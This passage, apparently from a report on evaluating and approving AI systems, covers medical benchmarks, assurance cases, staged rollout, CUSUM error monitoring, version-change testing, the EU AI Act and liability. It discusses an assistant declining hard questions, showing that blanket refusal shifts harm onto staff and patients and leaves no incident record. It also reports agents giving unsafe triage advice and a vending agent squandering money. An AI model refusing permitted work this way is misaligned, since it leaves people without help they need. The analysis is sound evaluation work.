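These scores combine errors and omissions, so they are not error rates. Suppose a reply could earn 40 points. One reply earns 38 but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous dose, while another loses no points for errors but misses 10 by leaving out details the patient could safely do without. Both score 75%. A hospital using HealthBench would need to see how often replies lost points for errors, and how severe those errors were. It should also look at the worst of several attempts, because when OpenAI took the worst of 16 replies to each question, o3's score fell by about a third.

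NOHARM, a benchmark released in December 2025, measures harm more directly. It uses 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the benefit or harm each would cause. Of the 31 models tested, the worst made severely harmful recommendations in 22% of cases. The best models were about ten percentage points safer than the generalist doctors they were compared with.

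About 77% of the errors were omissions, in which the model left out something the patient needed. Scores on medical-knowledge tests and other AI benchmarks correlated with safety at only 0.61 to 0.64, so they explained about 40% of the variation in safety between models.

### Why omissions need their own score

A medical answer can be correct in every sentence and still harm the patient if it omits a blood test or a warning about another drug. If a benchmark counts only wrong statements, a model can improve its score by saying less.

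In an invented example, a hospital tests two assistants on 100 questions about a drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A safe answer must include the right dose and a reminder to check the patient's potassium.

| | Wrong doses | Missing reminders | Answers with either error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant A | 2 | 40 | 40 to 42 |
| Assistant B | 4 | 5 | 5 to 9 |

Assistant A looks twice as good if the hospital counts only wrong doses. Whether B is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Two wrong doses may do more harm than 35 missing reminders if the ward already checks potassium every morning. The hospital can compare the harm only if it counts the two kinds of error separately.

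Omissions are also harder for staff to catch because they leave no statement to check against the source, as when the bank's system fails to find a debt limit. To score omissions, experts must agree beforehand on what an answer must include, and sometimes they don't, as with kidney function. The hospital also has to penalise padding. An assistant that recommended every possible test would omit nothing, but staff would soon stop reading its advice.

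### When a model does well and its users do not

Researchers at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

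When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% and 44% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition.

In the conversations, many users left out important symptoms that the model would have had if it had been given the full scenario. Models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but they often mentioned wrong ones too, and users could not tell which to believe. A benchmark that supplies all the facts and marks the model's own reply does not test whether users can describe the symptoms or recognise the right condition in the reply. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not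 show that they do.

A better model can also fail before any user gets involved. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on 60 written cases, varying the details to produce 960 replies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of its replies to emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. No patients took part, so the study did not test how people would act on the advice.

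Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checked clinicians' notes during visits and showed a green, yellow or red signal. In a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

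The tool avoided both problems from the Oxford trial. It checked the notes without users having to ask the right question, and those users were trained to judge its warnings. Penda also had to coach staff to act on red signals. But the reviewing doctors judged written records, so some of the improvement could be better note-taking. About 4% of patients in each group reported not feeling better afterwards, and the small difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also helped run the study of its own model. Faulty advice can mislead trained doctors too, so a good result with one tool does not show that clinicians will catch another tool's errors.

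### Choosing evidence for the dose assistant

The dose assistant's position on the FDA's first axis depends on how the hospital sets it up. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified what evidence each part of the grid would need, so the last column is only a suggestion. Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| What the assistant does | Position on the activity axis | Evidence to ask for |
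|---|---|---|
| Shows the dosing instructions for a drug | Gives information | Benchmark and past questions |
| Names a dose for this patient | Directs action | Shadow deployment, then a comparison of staff with and without it |
| Enters an order for a pharmacist to approve | Acts under supervision | Planted errors to measure the pharmacists' catch rate |
| Changes the rate of an infusion pump | Acts alone | Prospective clinical study, and dose limits in separate software |

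The possible consequences of a wrong answer depend on the drug. A wrong amount of skin cream rarely matters, but a wrong insulin dose can kill. The hospital could reduce the possible consequences by blocking questions about insulin and other high-risk drugs at first. If it allows them, it should choose evidence that suits the risk of those drugs, not the risk of the average question.

When the assistant names a dose and a nurse decides whether to give it, the benchmark is the one calculated earlier: 3,000 answers without an error on the riskiest tenth of questions. Many of these questions should involve doses that depend on weight or kidney function. Some should contain an impossible value, such as a weight of 70 kg for a two-year-old, to test whether the assistant objects.

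Three months of shadow deployment would then add about 12,500 real questions. If the assistant's hidden answer differed from the dose staff actually gave in 4% of cases, pharmacists would have to settle 500 cases, which would take 125 hours at 15 minutes each. The real questions would reveal abbreviations and combinations of illnesses that the test writers had not thought of. The comparison would miss cases where staff and the assistant made the same error.

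Neither step shows whether nurses choose better doses when they have the assistant. For that, the hospital needs a comparison. If error rates without and with the assistant are $p_1$ and $p_2$, a common formula for the number of cases in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall in wrong doses from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 cases per group, which is practical with simulated patients. Detecting a fall in dangerous doses from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes about 47,000 per group. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the cases are independent. The hospital can therefore find out whether the assistant reduces ordinary errors, but for the rarest ones it will have to rely on the benchmark and on fixed dose limits.

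### Wrong advice and withheld advice

An assistant that declined every question would never give a wrong dose, but staff would still have to choose the dose. As an invented example, suppose it declines the hardest 5,000 of its 50,000 questions, and 1% of its answers to those, or 50, would have been dangerous. If pharmacists answer them instead and get 0.2% dangerously wrong, there are ten dangerous answers. If no pharmacist is available and nurses working alone get 2% dangerously wrong, there are 100. At these rates, declining reduces harm only if pharmacists take at least 56% of the questions, and that ignores any harm from waiting. Whether the assistant should decline a question can therefore depend on whether a pharmacist is available at that hour.

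The FDA treats escalation in the same way. A tool that fails to send a patient to hospital may delay vital treatment, but one that sends everybody wastes resources, frightens patients and teaches them to ignore it. If $p$ is the chance of an emergency, $M$ the harm of missing one and $U$ the harm of an unnecessary visit, the tool should send the patient when

$$p > \frac{U}{U+M}.$$

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for recommending a visit is a 1% chance of an emergency. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and a developer worried mainly about lawsuits may choose a different one from a doctor in a crowded emergency department.

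Hospitals are also more likely to hear about harm from an assistant's wrong answers than from its refusals. A wrong dose may lead to an incident report that mentions the assistant, but there may be no record of a patient who waited two hours because the assistant declined to answer. A hospital could log every refusal and have a pharmacist check a sample to see what staff did next and whether the patient was worse off.

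## Approving a system and keeping the approval valid

The bank now has an error limit, test results and a plan for review, but somebody still has to decide whether these justify using the system. An *assurance case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It lets a colleague who disagrees point to the step they reject, which is hard to do with a folder of test reports.

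### An assurance case for the loan system

The writer begins with a *top claim* that is specific enough for evidence to refute, then splits it into *subclaims* that together would make it true. Each subclaim needs evidence and a list of *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the subclaim if they were correct.

Suppose the bank wants to approve a newer system and keep its present reviewers. The bank's top claim is that it will act on at most 100 wrong figures a year and at most one wrong debt limit every ten years. The bank's numbers, including these test results, are still invented.

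| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system gets at most 0.125% of figures wrong | No errors in 2,400 figures, each from a different agreement | The test files left out some amendments |
| Reviewers catch at least 60% of its errors | They caught 260 of 400 planted errors | Real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones |
| The system reads at most 200,000 figures a year | Software blocks any more | Staff use another AI tool for the overflow |
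| Two clerks, reading each debt limit without seeing the system's answer, miss at most one of its errors in 200 | They missed none on 60 agreements that the system had misread | The clerks misread the same clauses as the system |

The first three subclaims support the limit of 100, because 200,000 × 0.00125 × 0.4 = 100. They leave no margin, so a small shortfall in any of them could invalidate the top claim.

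The last subclaim is the weakest. Suppose the new system, like the old one, gets 20 of the 10,000 debt limits wrong each year, so the clerks can miss no more than one in 200 of these errors. By the rule of three, 60 clean results show only that they miss no more than one in 20, which would still let a wrong debt limit through every year. Showing that they miss no more than one in 200 would take 600 agreements that the system had misread, and at 20 a year the bank would need 30 years to collect them.

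The bank could write artificial agreements instead, but they may not be as confusing as real ones. It might do better to seek other evidence, such as each borrower's written confirmation of the debt limit, but a borrower has little reason to correct a limit that is too high.

The case also has to state when it stops applying. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a case before giving a system more autonomy, and their template ends with the case's limits and the changes that call for a new assessment. The bank would list the model version, the prompt, the permitted documents and the person who can withdraw approval.

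### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. A British military accident supports this criticism. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

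The usual reply is that listing defeaters forces people to look for evidence against the system. The bank could assign the list to somewho gains nothing from approval, and wait to approve the system until that person has received an answer to every doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumption behind it and its possible impact. This record matters most for doubts that the team dismisses, because it lets later reviewers check the reasoning.

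The reply is weaker if the doubts are trivial. A team can list 20 easy ones, answer them all and look thorough, and *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. AI can produce doubts quickly, but they may be vague. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 that AI wrote for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. One doubt was that the cruise control relied on a "black box" whose failures might be unpredictable. The analysis rated the AI's reason for this doubt as generic, and it would apply to almost any language model. A doubt such as "The system can't open the folder that holds recent amendments" would be more useful to the bank, because somebody can check it.

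### Releasing the system in stages

The bank can gather much of this evidence by giving the system real work in stages. Before the first stage starts, the bank should write down the condition for leaving each one, so that nobody adjusts the conditions to fit the results.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | For two months the system reads every new agreement, but the bank uses only its clerks' figures | No errors in 2,400 random figures |
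| Limited use | Staff use the system for 20,000 figures and review them all | Reviewers find fewer than 23 real errors and at least 260 of 400 planted ones |
| Wider use | The system reads all approved document types | Six months without a monitoring alarm before any increase in volume |

The limit of 23 is based on an error rate of 0.125%. At that rate, 20,000 figures contain about 25 errors, and reviewers who catch 60% of them find about 15. They would find 23 or more by chance only 3% of the time. A very low count may mean that the reviewers have stopped looking, in which case they will also miss the planted errors.

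The unseen stage can't test the reviewers, because nobody sees the system's answers. It also requires the clerks to spend about 2,800 hours reading two months of figures by hand. For limited use, the bank should choose agreements at random from all the types it plans to approve. If it starts with standard agreements because they are easy, success will be weak evidence that the system can handle amended ones.

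Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. An agent meant to write to borrowers would therefore start by drafting letters for staff to send. If the system fails a condition, the bank has to go back a stage, so it should not move its clerks to other jobs too early.

### Detecting a slow rise in errors

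The bank's monthly check, described earlier, audits 200 random figures and raises an alarm if two or more are wrong. It ignores months with a single error, however many there are in a row. A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score instead. If $x_t$ is the number of errors in month $t$, the score is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

The allowance $k$ lies between the number of errors the bank expects in a sample when the system is working normally and the number it wants to detect. The sample contains 0.25 errors on average at an error rate of 0.125%, and one at 0.5%, so the bank might set $k$ at 0.5 and raise the alarm when the score reaches 2.

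| Month | Errors in 200 figures | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.0 (alarm) |

In these nine months the auditors found six errors in 1,800 figures, an error rate of 0.33%, well above the limit. The simpler rule would not have raised an alarm, because no month had two errors.

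If the true error rate stays at 0.125%, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every six years, compared with once every three for the simpler rule. But it takes slightly longer on average to detect a sudden rise to 0.5% (4.4 months instead of 3.8). By then the system would have made about 370 errors, and about 150 would have got past the reviewers. A larger sample would shorten the delay, but each extra figure takes five minutes to check.

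### Incident reports and repairs

Staff and borrowers will also report errors that the audit missed. These reports help the bank find causes, but the bank can't calculate an error rate from them unless it also counts how often people used the system, just as the California disengagement counts meant little without the miles driven.

Because they counted miles, Pan and colleagues could also test whether each company's cars improved. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, both more than chance would explain. Waymo's seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the standard model predicts. After allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change.

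Engineers call the recommended repair-and-retest loop FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Someone records each failure, along with its severity, the system version and how much the system had been used. Engineers then find the cause, make a repair and compare the failure rates before and after it. For an AI system, the repair might be retraining, a new instruction or narrower permissions.

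Suppose bank staff report 12 wrong repayment dates in 50,000 readings. The bank finds that the system sometimes swaps the day and the month, and changes the prompt. Staff then report five wrong dates in the next 40,000 readings. The rate has almost halved, but a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time in six even if the new prompt had no effect. The bank can learn more by testing the new prompt on new agreements with ambiguous dates, and on other figures in case the system now misreads those more often. It should also continue the random audits, since reports may have fallen only because staff stopped reporting errors.

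The loop requires good records. Al-Refai and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and documented changes to an agent's memory, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. An agent that learns from its own work can change without an update from the supplier. Pan and colleagues would treat each change it keeps as a repair that needs its own version number and test.

### When the evidence expires

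Test results apply to the system and setting that produced them. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine, and the business lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that a later version did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the Wall Street Journal tried the same system in its own building, the agent ordered live fish, gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000.

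The bank can decide in advance which tests each kind of change should trigger.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, or settings such as temperature | Comparison with the old version, cut-offs for withholding answers, and planted errors that resemble the new model's mistakes |
| Prompt or reply format | Comparison with the old version |
| Tool, such as scanning software | Random sample of the documents it handles |
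| Source collection, such as a new type of agreement | Separate test of the new documents |
| Task or number of figures | Calculation of the error limit, then any test that no longer meets it |

Comparing two versions can take far less work than repeating the full test. Suppose the bank runs both on 20,000 figures and they disagree on 30. A clerk checks those 30 in two and a half hours, whereas the full test of 2,400 figures takes 200 hours. The new version is right on 15, the old one on 12, and neither on three. So the new version makes three fewer errors, but 12 of its errors are new, and the bank should check whether any of those 12 is in a debt limit.

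The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make in the same way, so it is useful only if the bank has already measured the old version's error rate. The result is also uncertain because there are so few disagreements. The new version could actually make five or six more errors in 20,000 than the old one, which would raise a rate of 0.125% to about 0.15%, so a system that only just met its limit would need the full test again.

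The bank can't do any of this if the supplier replaces the old version overnight. A contract can require, say, 60 days' notice of any change to the model, prompts, tools or settings, including changes made by a company that rents the model to the supplier. Notice is of little use unless the bank can keep the old version running while it tests the new one. Urgent security fixes may need to happen sooner, so the contract could allow them immediately if the supplier reports them the same day and the bank can switch to manual reading.

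### The EU AI Act

Alongside the sector rules described earlier, the EU's AI Act imposes duties across industries, mainly for *high-risk* systems. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. It doesn't set a minimum figure, but suppliers must state the accuracy level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. A buyer can compare that level with its own limit if both use the same definition of an error.

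Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and cited late standards as one of the difficulties. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing an individual's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The hospital's dose assistant would probably belong to the second group if European device rules required an independent assessment. The bank's reader of corporate loans and the engineering firm's load assistant are probably not high-risk.

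The late documents are *harmonised standards*, which turn the law's general duties into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a supplier follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume it complies unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard was ready.

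That standard is EN 18286, which Digital Policy Alert lists as applicable from 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers a supplier's quality management system, so following it does not show how often the supplier's AI is wrong. The standards on human oversight and risk management were still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). For the accuracy standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a project start date of 4 August 2026, although this may mark a reorganisation of earlier work. CEN-CENELEC had aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026, according to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

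The delay gives suppliers time to prepare, but it may leave some systems permanently outside the rules. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that most systems sold before the new dates would not have to comply unless their makers significantly modified them. Critics feared that companies would rush risky products to market. Buyers should therefore ask when a system first went on sale and whether later updates have brought it under the Act.

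Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act assumes a system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release. This assumption suits a program that reads one figure at a time better than an agent that chooses its own tools. They consider the Act's tests of accuracy and consistency poorly suited to agents. They think robustness fits agents better but is hard to achieve.

### NIST's draft guidance

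The United States has no comparable federal law, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, offers voluntary guidance. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework is named after testing, evaluation, verification and validation. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators define their objectives, build tests for the setting where people will use the system, take measurements and then question the evidence, which is much like looking for defeaters. The framework was a first public draft in 2026, so a supplier's claim to follow it is not a certification and does not establish the system's error rate.

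### Liability and insurance

New EU product liability rules, which explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product, apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume either one when it seems likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that its own later update introduces.

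The rules compensate people for death, injury and some damage to private property, but they don't compensate companies for lost profits. A patient harmed by the dose assistant might therefore have a claim against its manufacturer. The bank could not use the rules to recover its losses from a wrong debt limit, so it would need a contract that made the supplier pay, and many software contracts cap such payments. A hospital that substantially modifies an assistant may count as its manufacturer. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its assurance case. This gives the manufacturer a reason to leave doubts out of the case, although a doubt it had recorded and tested may be easier to defend than one it had ignored.

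Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. These exclusions do not appear in every policy, so the bank, the engineering firm and the hospital should each ask their insurer in writing whether it covers a wrong AI answer that a member of staff approved.

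Other insurers sell cover for AI that underperforms. The start-up Armilla launched such a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could cover the resulting legal claims. To claim on the policy, a company would need to have measured the chatbot's initial error rate and kept monitoring records that showed the decline.
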